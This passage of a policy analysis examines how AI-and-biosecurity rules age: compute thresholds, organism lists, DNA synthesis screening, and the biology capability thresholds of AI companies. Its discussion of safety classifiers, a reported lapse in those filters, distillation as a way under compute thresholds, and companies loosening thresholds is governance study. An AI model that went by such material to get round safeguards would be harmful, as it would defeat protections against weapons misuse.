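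The study also shows how a bottleneck can move. Generating candidates was easy, since the models wrote about 2,500 for every one the team tested. Making them was harder, and some designs failed because their DNA was too difficult to assemble. About one in 18 of those tested worked. CAS concludes that building and testing are now a bigger obstacle than computing to using such phages in medicine, because the number of designs to build and screen rises much faster than the computing cost as genomes get longer. A forecaster who extrapolated from progress in design to larger genomes would be tracking the stage that had already become easy.

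The committee's leading indicator, new datasets linking viruses' genes to their effects, would probably have given little warning of the phages, because the phage models learned from collections of natural genomes. The committee had proposed an "if-then" strategy, in which such signs trigger a fresh assessment. One suggested trigger was a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus". Experts could reasonably disagree about whether the phages met this criterion, because the success rate was about 6% and what counts as novel is disputed.

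### Two horizon scans

A horizon scan is one way to study both fields together, since the people interviewed can describe how the fields affect each other. For the first of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's two 2026 scans, Teran combined published research with the views of 21 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations. The interviews took place in late 2025 and the scan came out in March 2026. It is meant to cover three years, though Teran groups the predictions into two periods, 6 to 18 months and 2 to 5 years.

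Over the shorter period, Teran expected AI agents to get much better at using biological software, mainly for analysing data rather than designing organisms. New protein and genome models would produce designs that needed less laboratory testing, and systems that design, test and refine molecules in a loop would probably emerge. Automated laboratories would move towards operating with no people in the room, which concerns Teran because oversight now relies partly on trained scientists noticing that something looks wrong.

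Teran thought that in 2 to 5 years, researchers might specify a biological function and leave an AI system to design and build something that performs it. But according to the scan, limited training data would probably still hold the models back on functions far from anything known. Among other disagreements, some of the experts considered Evo, a genome language model, revolutionary, while others found it underwhelming.

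The second scan covers events up to 1 April 2026, about five months after the first set of interviews. Teran found that the trajectory had continued "largely as expected", with steady improvements in protein design and coding agents. Automation had not brought the transformation some people anticipated. The larger changes were in money and policy. AI companies were buying biotechnology firms and forming partnerships with laboratories, while cuts in American research funding had left some university groups unable to start new projects. These changes affect how fast the technology develops and who controls it.

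Before the scan appeared, Teran had to add a supplement headed "Step-Changes in Frontier LLM Capabilities". Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview on 8 April, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. The greatest leap was in cybersecurity, but Mythos also solved 30% of the problems that a panel of experts had failed to solve in a new test of biological data analysis. Teran took the cybersecurity result as a sign that later models could make similar leaps in biology.

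The supplement also complicates the reported pause in connecting models to biological tools. On 16 April OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biology and drug discovery, to selected customers, with a plug-in that links to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. The companies may have been cautious about public access while preparing products for vetted customers. The experts interviewed in March could not have reported this unless they knew the companies' plans.

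The two scans are hard to score against each other. The 36,000 experiments by OpenAI and Ginkgo could count as the closed loop that Teran had predicted for the following 6 to 18 months, or as a limited version that covered a single workflow. In the second scan, Teran makes the stronger prediction that within 2 to 5 years such systems will also retrain the AI model on each round of results, so that every cycle improves the next. These systems could remove the need for the laboratory expertise that currently limits who can turn a design into something real, which would ease one of the hardest stages in the chain model. Teran warns that the gains could be rapid, hard to anticipate and hard to reverse. If so, earlier trends would be a poor guide to their speed.

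## Why do rules on AI and biology go out of date?

Nobody can inspect an AI model or a planned experiment and measure how much harm it could do. Legislators and regulators therefore base rules on a proxy, something easy to check that tends to accompany the danger. In AI and biology, they have used the amount of computing that goes into a model, the technique a scientist uses, the names of organisms, and the resemblance between a DNA order and sequences known to be harmful. A proxy is useful only while it tracks the danger, and progress in either field can make it unreliable. But a new president withdrew or replaced several American rules before anyone could find out how well their proxies worked.

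### Two explanations for the lag

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, called the basic difficulty the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of the book's examples is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

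Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, and advised people to prefer decisions they could easily reverse. Biological AI makes that advice hard to follow. Cars took decades to become hard to control, but software that anyone can download is hard to control from the day of its release, because nobody can recall the copies. Of the 57 leading tools the Global Risk Index assessed, 82.5% had at least one open-source component, according to Chan and colleagues.

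Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gave a different explanation in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), a chapter in a book on what its editors called the "pacing problem". He argued that law falls behind as technology speeds up because many laws assume that technology will stay roughly as it was when legislators wrote them, and because the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update those laws have been getting slower.

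A faster legislature would help with Marchant's problem but not with Collingridge's, since legislators still wouldn't know what to forbid. Biosecurity has both problems. Teran notes that by spring 2026 OpenAI was releasing a new version of GPT-5 about every six weeks. The White House issued its latest policy on DNA synthesis 15 months after its own deadline, enough time for about ten such releases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, the American government developed many of its laboratory rules in response to specific events, as one would expect if the need for a rule becomes clear only after something has gone wrong.

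The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the American system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain kinds of threat. This is a stronger claim than Marchant's, because a system that was only slow would eventually catch up.

### The cost of early or vague rules

Governments could write rules early, or write them so broadly that they never need updating, but both approaches have drawbacks.

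An early rule is partly a guess about what the technology will become. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators had to add them before the law was finished. A rule can also be hard to correct once companies have adapted to it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) includes regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own regulation, among the risks for DNA synthesis policy.

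Vague rules age more slowly but are harder to obey. Lawyers distinguish a precise rule, such as a speed limit, from a vaguer standard, such as a duty to drive safely. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow argued that rules take more work to write, because somebody has to decide in advance exactly what they allow, while standards take more work to apply, because somebody has to judge each case. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often, and standards suit rare ones that differ from each other.

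A standard can cover a technology that its drafters never imagined, if the people applying it are competent. In comments on American research policy, MITRE (2023), a non-profit that does research for the US government, pointed out that some institutions have whole departments with expertise in pathogens and biosecurity, while others have one person overseeing all research. Both kinds of institution can reach the same answer using a fixed list, but under a broad standard the same experiment might go ahead at one university and not at another.

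### Training compute

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government about their largest AI models, including training plans and safety test results. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order gave no reason for choosing either number, and both were to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition.

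The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The model's developer then has to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can amend the threshold. Biological AI tools generally fall outside this part of the Act, whatever their size, because it covers only general-purpose models.

The lower American line made sense because biological AI tools are comparatively small. A common approximation for the compute needed to train a model is:

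Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training data

Evo 2, one of the two genome models that researchers used to design new phages, has 40 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns) and was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA. Training it therefore took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, which is about 20 times the biological line and a fiftieth of the general line. The other model, Evo 1, had 7 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion letters, which gives roughly 10^22 operations, well below the biological line. The biological line would therefore have covered Evo 2 but not Evo 1, although the same team used both for the same purpose. In practice it applied to neither, because Evo 1 was too small and Evo 2 came out in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order.

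A fixed compute threshold also becomes less meaningful as developers learn to train models more efficiently. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. On that trend, an ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 in December 2026, which is below both the EU and American thresholds. The estimate is uncertain. The researchers' range for the halving time was five to 14 months, which gives a December 2026 figure between about 5 × 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^25.

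Using models has become cheaper too. Epoch AI estimated in "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster than that average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop. These figures show how quickly the price of an ability can fall, but they don't measure training compute directly, because cheaper chips and more efficient software also lower the cost of running a model.

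A second weakness of training thresholds is that they don't count computing done after training. A model often gives better answers if it uses more computing to work on a problem for longer, or to make many attempts and choose the best. If the price of a given quality of answer falls 13-fold in a year, the same budget buys 13 times as many attempts.

Distillation can also keep a capable model below a compute threshold. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model acquires some of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model, to train several much smaller models, one of which outscored OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. The EU counts the compute that a developer uses to generate training data, but generating the examples takes far less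 compute than training the large model did. A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered distilled models that cost more than a certain amount to make.

The weakness is worst for small specialist tools. Boltz-1 needed only a quarter of AlphaFold 3's training compute, so a compute threshold set just below AlphaFold 3 would have missed it. A rule that applies to one model at a time also cannot account for what a general-purpose model can do with the specialist tools it operates.

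Fixed compute thresholds can also cover too many models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was one of the first models trained with more than 10^25 operations. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold will increasingly cover models that are no longer close to the most capable, while still excluding some small tools that are more worrying.

The best argument for compute thresholds is that a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before the model exists, because it has to plan and pay for the chips. A threshold based on what a model can do can't be applied until there is a model to test with benchmarks or trials. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), add that outsiders can check compute more easily than most other properties of a model. They recommend using it as a first filter to identify models that need closer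 study, but oppose using it alone to decide which safeguards a model requires. Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, to support the thresholds governments have chosen.

Hooker's objection is stronger for biological tools than for general-purpose models. The leading general-purpose models still take enormous amounts of compute to train, so a compute threshold will catch them, and a false alarm means some paperwork for a large company. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent (both illustrative figures). Training a model with 10^26 operations would then cost about $140 million, which few organisations can afford. Training one with 10^23 would cost about $140,000, which many university laboratories could afford.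 With the lower threshold, a regulator would have to watch far more developers and would still miss tools like Evo 1.

### Techniques and lists of organisms

Biologists saw proxies for risk go out of date long before AI. In the 1970s the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) wrote safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, then a new technique for combining genetic material from different sources. Using the technique was a reasonable proxy for risk while it was rare and its dangers were unknown. It's now routine, and much of the research that uses it is harmless. Scientists can also work with dangerous natural pathogens without using it.

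NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards and has fewer requirements for low-risk work. NIH's comparison of the two (2026) shows that the draft would also cover toxins and unmodified agents that cause human disease. The old proxy had therefore become both too narrow and too broad, and NIH took nearly 50 years to propose replacing it.

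The list of "select agents" is a stricter kind of rule. US laboratories need government approval to hold the pathogens and toxins on it. The Congressional Research Service describes the programme as the only federal oversight of laboratory biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable legal penalties. A list suits criminal law because a laboratory can know for certain whether it holds something on it. But a list can only cover known threats. The government must review the list at least every two years, and a new threat stays off it until officials have recognised the threat and completed the process for adding it.

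The U.S. government used lists for research policy too. In 2012, the Federation of American Scientists reported that a new policy on dual-use research applied to 15 specified agents and toxins. Its successor, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), extended coverage to every select agent, every pathogen in NIH's highest risk group and most of those in the next highest. It also had a second category, for pathogens that could cause a pandemic, which was based on what a pathogen could do rather than on its name. The drafters admitted that "No policy or set of guidelines can anticipate every possible situation". They offered only voluntary guidance for purely computational research.

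The current U.S. policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, drops the list of organisms and describes itself as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". Cobb's summary for a federation of scientific societies, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), explains that oversight now centres on the possible consequences of research. The policy applies to work with any biological agent if the work could have one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily, and could seriously harm society.

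The new policy still contains a list, but of seven outcomes. Most of them also appear, in slightly different words, among the nine outcomes in the 2024 policy and the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 one. Officials greatly expanded the list of organisms in 2024 and abandoned it two years later, while the outcomes they worried about hardly changed. Outcomes therefore seem to be a more durable proxy than organisms, probably because they are closer to the harm.

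They are also harder to apply. Under the policy, the government won't fund research with a "substantial risk" of producing one of the outcomes, but after an independent review, it may fund research that "could potentially" produce one. In *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, Baer (2026), a lawyer who advises research institutions, lists this distinction first among the policy's open questions. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Some scientists may avoid useful work near the line because they can't tell where it is. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some people who support tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will make the rules less clear.

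The White House's new policy on high-risk life sciences research mostly leaves out AI. Researchers may use software to design new biological agents unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The restrictions begin when researchers request funding to make a dangerous design in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology instead of imposing a ban. Drawing the line between design and laboratory work is sensible while laboratory work remains the harder part. If automated laboratories made it easy to turn a design into a real agent, the restrictions would begin very late in the process.

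### Similarity to known sequences

Companies that make DNA to order usually screen each order by comparing it with sequences known to be harmful. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes a shared tool, the Common Mechanism, which uses several methods, including a search for the closest match among regulated pathogens. This kind of similarity test relies on a list of organisms, so it becomes outdated when the list does.

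Similarity is still an understandable choice for a legal test. Orders arrive constantly, and software can compare them with a database quickly and consistently. The company can then show an inspector exactly what it checked. Having an expert judge every order would be slow and expensive, so in Kaplow's terms this is a case for a rule.

Teran and others at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) are concerned that screening for similarity could miss harmful designs, because AI tools may soon produce ones that don't resemble anything on a watchlist. Teran reports that analysts therefore doubt whether the approach in S.3741, a Senate bill that would make screening compulsory, is sufficient. Teran recommends also checking what a sequence is likely to do. This would test for the danger more directly, much as the new research policy did by focusing on outcomes instead of organisms. It would also be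 harder, because reliable data on what sequences do are scarce. For now, checks on function are more plausible as an addition to similarity checks than as a replacement for them.

### Rules that end for political reasons

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and less than 15 months after Biden had signed it. Nobody had shown by then that the order's compute thresholds were set at the wrong level. California used the higher threshold, 10^26 operations, to define the models covered by its AI safety law of September 2025. But it did not adopt the lower threshold, the only one written specifically for biological models.

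On 5 May 2025 Trump signed another order, on the safety and security of biological research. In it he directed officials to revise or replace two of the previous administration's policies, one that had only just taken effect and one that had not yet done so.

| US policy | Issued | Start date | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting lines for AI models | October 2023 | Early 2024 | Revoked January 2025 |
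| DNA synthesis screening framework | April 2024 | 26 April 2025, for federally funded buyers | Replaced 5 November 2026 |
| Dual-use research policy | May 2024 | 6 May 2025 | Replaced 20 July 2026 |

The framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening had applied to buyers for nine days when the president ordered a new one, according to the start date in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. The research policy took effect the day after he ordered its replacement.

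The order allowed 90 days for the new screening framework and 120 for the research policy. By September 2025, both deadlines had passed without a replacement (Britschgi, 2025). The research policy arrived more than ten months late. It is the fifth federal policy or guidance document on this kind of research since 2012, so universities have had to adjust to a new one every three or four years.

The policy is also not yet fully in operation. In a late July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH told scientists that projects it had paused in 2025 would stay paused until it had set its own requirements. By Baer's count, agencies had until 17 November 2026 to publish guidance, and universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up review committees. The affected scientists had already waited more than a year when the policy came out, and some of their projects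 may turn out to be permissible.

The screening policy's requirements changed as well as its date. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers declared their own compliance, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published in November 2026, describes a stricter system. People who receive federal life sciences funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, whose screening software the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding.

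The policy comes fully into force in October 2027, four years after Biden's AI order first called for a screening framework. It will not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal research money. NTI also notes that NIST's work is "subject to the availability of funding", and that a future administration can revise the whole policy, as the current one did with the previous policy.

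Political turnover has therefore delayed screening requirements, but policy is still moving toward them. Hopkins attributes this to an unusual combination of support from both parties, concern about national security, and an industry that wants the requirements written into law. Nextgov reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed an open letter asking legislators to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. The reporting thresholds for AI models had no similar coalition supporting them in Washington, which may be one reason nothing replaced them when the order was revoked.

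An act of Congress would be harder for the next president to undo and could cover private buyers. Bills to require screening were before both chambers in November 2026, but Hopkins identifies congressional gridlock as a major obstacle. A statute would also be slower to correct if its proxy failed. The EU's compute threshold has outlasted Biden's partly because it is in a statute, which would also keep it in place if it stopped identifying the models that matter.

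## Can a rule be triggered by what an AI system can do?

Training compute, lists of organisms and similarity to known sequences are all proxies for a danger that is hard to measure. An if-then rule is triggered by what a model can do, which is closer to the danger itself. A company or government describes an AI ability that would be dangerous and commits in advance to a particular response if a model has it. The people who write the rule don't have to predict when that will happen.

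A rule triggered by an AI system's capabilities has four parts: a description of the capability, a test for it, a response, and someone who decides whether the condition is met. The test is easy for a town that plans to evacuate when the river reaches a mark on a bridge. In biology, the test is the hard part because high benchmark scores don't prove that a model is dangerous, newer models are out by the time a trial ends, and nobody can safely test whether a model helps people cause actual harm.

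If-then rules don't remove the need for forecasting either. Safeguards take months to build, so a company has to start before its model reaches the threshold, which means estimating how close the model is. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, addressed this with a safety margin. Its tests were supposed to show that a model would stay below the threshold even after a sixfold increase in effective compute, which combines training compute with better training methods. A year later, Anthropic (2026) reported in its public log of changes to the policy that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the margin and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence, and it dropped the sixfold figure.

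### Anthropic acts on a doubt

Anthropic's policy in May 2025 set capability thresholds at which the company had to strengthen its protections, and listed the safeguards required at each. That month, Anthropic applied a stricter set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the biology threshold, but acted because it could no longer rule this out.

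The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) called this part of the policy a success. It said that its staff had built better classifiers because they needed to comply, that the cost to the company was reasonable, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one.

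The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, however, that the classifiers were missing from contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this itself in August 2026. The danger was probably limited, because contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, but for eleven months the company did not fully carry out the response its rule had triggered.

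In its February assessment, Anthropic was much less positive about the thresholds themselves. It had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so it could not make a strong case that the risk was either low or high. An extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic supported did not settle the question either, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

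The ambiguity did little to weaken Anthropic's own precautions, because the company could take them without being sure that a model had crossed a threshold. It was much more harmful to the plan of using thresholds to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a crossing would help convince other companies and governments to act as well, but a company that isn't sure whether its own model has crossed a threshold has little evidence to show them.

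Anthropic therefore rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The company had previously promised to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry list on its own. The change was smaller in biology than elsewhere. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the company still commits to at least ASL-3 protections at both of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. But its remaining promises to delay a model apply only to systems that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and only in certain competitive situations, so crossing a biology threshold would not trigger them.

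### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has two thresholds that cover biology, CB-1 and CB-2 (for "chemical and biological").

A model meets CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The response is to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections: classifiers, checks on trusted users who receive exemptions, payments to outsiders who find weaknesses, and security against theft of the model.

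A model meets CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic defines this threshold more precisely than most companies define theirs. The definition assumes that the model is helping a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The scarce expertise is that of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and the weapon could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. If a model meets CB-2, Anthropic will apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of biological requests, identify the most worrying routes to harm, and share policy recommendations with governments.

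Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each risk assessment. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must also approve. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. A finding on biology alone doesn't trigger an outside review, although the Trust can request one.

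When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported treating the model as meeting CB-1 but not CB-2 under these definitions. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, "with some uncertainty", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not overcome several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying.

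In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. In its exercise with expert teams, 27 of the 32 participants in two research scenarios said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But the reports scored poorly on feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model made frequent, subtle errors of judgement, such as overestimating how new a minor variation on existing work was. A world-leading specialist would be expected to avoid such errors, so they are relevant to a threshold about replacing specialists. Mowshowitz agreed with the finding but was not convinced that this method would detect a sudden improvement in advance.

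Tests like this are also slow. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the website of a group called MCNAIR, says Anthropic's conclusion depended heavily on labor-intensive tests. As far as the MCNAIR reviewers knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026. Anthropic issued findings on four models between June and November, and it may not be able to assemble teams of experts for every model if releases become more frequent.

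Deciding whether a model has reached CB-2 may matter less than it seems. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biology safeguards as its Fable models, even though it judged that none of these models had crossed the CB-2 threshold. Those safeguards block a wider range of requests, which is the main protection the policy requires at CB-2. Anthropic therefore seems to have carried out much of the response already, and formally crossing the threshold would mostly add the work on routes to harm and the advice to governments.

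### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has two levels for biology, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, has one level for this kind of misuse. The table summarizes these levels alongside Anthropic's.

| Level | What the model would have to do | Published position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain and use known weapons | Safeguards applied since May 2025 |
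| OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help with known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Safeguards applied since July 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Early warning in August 2025; Gemini 3 Pro judged below the level in November 2025 |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace scarce expertise needed for new weapons | Mythos 5.2 judged below the level in November 2026 |
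| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or do the whole job without people | Separate tests in use by November 2026 |

All three companies have acted while still uncertain about what a model could do. OpenAI first applied its High safeguards in July 2025, to ChatGPT Agent, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below the actual capability level to give itself time to prepare. Its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold in August 2025, and the company added safeguards without concluding that the model had reached the level itself.

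CB-1 and High are close enough that a model that meets one will probably meet the other. Google DeepMind's level is harder to compare. Anterola and colleagues point out that, for cyberattacks, OpenAI's equivalent levels depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow. The same model could therefore meet OpenAI's High level without meeting Google DeepMind's. The biology levels differ in a similar way, since anyone forecasting when Google DeepMind will find that its level has been met would have to consider the number of attackers and the state of public health as well as the model.

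The levels for new threats have less in common. A model can meet OpenAI's Critical level by working with laboratory equipment and no people, a possibility CB-2 does not mention. The Critical level also takes effect earlier, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards while such a model is still in development. GPT-6 Astra scored below the thresholds OpenAI set for its three new prediction tests, but those thresholds are provisional and aren't based on evidence about where danger begins.

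*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria call for an if-then structure in which a measured level of risk requires a measured level of protection. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development. Several judged their risk relative to their competitors', which could let standards slip across the industry at once.

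These scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, and a company with a vague document may still behave carefully. The criteria also hold a young industry to the standards of industries that have had decades of accidents to learn from. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion could have scored 54%, so immaturity explains only part of the shortfall. Vagueness is a particular problem for an if-then rule, which is meant to let outsiders know beforehand what will happen.

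### Do companies move the line as models approach it?

A company that sets its own threshold can also change it, and it has the most reason to do so when a valuable new model is about to cross it. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period.

The rewording of CB-2 is the most relevant case in biology. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) described the threat as moderately resourced groups, including teams with expert support, developing new weapons. Anthropic changed the threshold on 26 May, released Claude Opus 4.8 two days later, and released Mythos 5, then its most capable model, two weeks after that. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the new wording among the changes since February.

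ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a service that tracks companies' terms, notes that Anthropic presented the change as a clarification. But the two descriptions differ in substance. In February the model only had to assist such a team. Now it has to replace a rare specialist, which makes the threshold harder to meet. The February description also required a weapon capable of damage "far beyond" COVID-19, while now a comparable event is enough, which makes the threshold easier to meet.

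In *Anthropic Risk Report*, an August 2026 commentary, Mowshowitz considers the new wording a reasonable description of the main danger but worries that it leaves out other routes. For instance, a model could greatly help a team of ordinary competence at many stages without replacing a world-leading specialist at any of them. Anthropic's statements suggest that this gap is real. In August it said that Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", but maintained that the underlying model had not reached CB-2.

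On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic also changed a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It said widespread misuse of a model was more likely to come from a flaw in the filters than from theft by an employee. That is plausible, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier. In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic dropped a category for cyberattacks after saying it would work out the threshold later. Stelling and colleagues found similar weakening at other companies, often without a clear justification.

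Defenders of the revisions can reply that the early wording was poor. In 2023 nobody had written such a policy, and chatbots couldn't yet use computers or carry out long tasks. Anthropic left its higher safety levels largely undefined because it didn't know what they should require. It has also had to revise its AI research threshold repeatedly, and admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company that refused to correct a bad definition would apply expensive safeguards to harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

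The current CB-2 wording supports this reply because it states a baseline, a team and a scale of harm, which give an evaluator much more specific criteria to apply. But the new wording could be better and still have been introduced at a convenient time. Nobody has published a finding on Mythos 5 under both the old and new definitions, which would show whether the change affected the result.

Mowshowitz accepts that companies should sometimes be able to loosen a rule, because otherwise, he argues, they would never dare to write a strict one. But he thinks the standard for changing a rule in response to an approaching event is too low, and that companies should sometimes honour a threshold even when they have come to think it silly. He expects them to modify a threshold if a seemingly harmless model crosses it, and to take precautions with an obviously dangerous model that technically doesn't.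 If he is right, outsiders learn less from the written threshold than from the company's general reputation for caution, and having the rule is not much better than having none.

Anthropic already has some safeguards against revising its rules for convenience. Its board must approve changes in consultation with the Trust, and the company publishes every version with a list of what changed. Stelling and colleagues observe that without such records, outsiders can't easily distinguish sensible adaptation from retreat. But Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders aren't guaranteed a chance to object beforehand. A fixed delay between changing a threshold and applying the change to a new model would remove much of the suspicion, though the company would occasionally have to use a definition that everyone knows is flawed.

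### If-then rules for biological AI tools

Company thresholds cover a small number of general-purpose models, but not the biological AI tools that universities and small companies release, often for anyone to download. Two public proposals try to extend the if-then approach to these tools.

The National Academies' 2025 report recommended that the US Department of Defense and the AI Safety Institute, then the government's main centre for testing AI models, jointly develop an if-then strategy. Under this strategy, if a certain dataset appears, officials should look for AI models that could learn a worrying ability from it. If such a model appears, they should look for attempts to use it. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a commentary from the University of Virginia, reproduces and explains the recommendation. In one of the recommendation's examples, better data on how viruses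 spread would prompt a search for models that predict spread.

This approach has an advantage over a company threshold because the chain begins before the dangerous model exists. The commentary praises it for allowing useful research to continue until there is a concrete reason for concern. But in these examples, the "then" is nearly always more monitoring or assessment. If an assessment was alarming, someone would still have to decide what to do, with no prior agreement on whether to restrict the tool, the data or neither. The approach also relied on a decision-maker whose role could change. In June 2025, three months after the report came out, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute and gave it a mission with more emphasis on competitiveness.

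The second proposal attaches policy responses to the thresholds. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND framework published in December 2026, describes several hazardous abilities of biological AI tools, sets a risk threshold for each, and matches it with responses. Some responses are preparations policymakers can make before a tool crosses the threshold. Berke, Haydon and colleagues (2026) argue that no existing mechanism ties restrictions to specific advances in these tools, and that current oversight can't respond to a new hazard in close to real time.

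Specialists at a workshop summarised in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* strongly favoured "modular" if-then frameworks that link concrete triggers to responses chosen in advance. Officials could then replace one outdated trigger and its response without reopening the rest. This would suit biological AI tools, whose abilities improve at very different rates. RAND also appears to think there is time to set up such a framework. In August 2026, Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* quoted another RAND report's lead author, who believed that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

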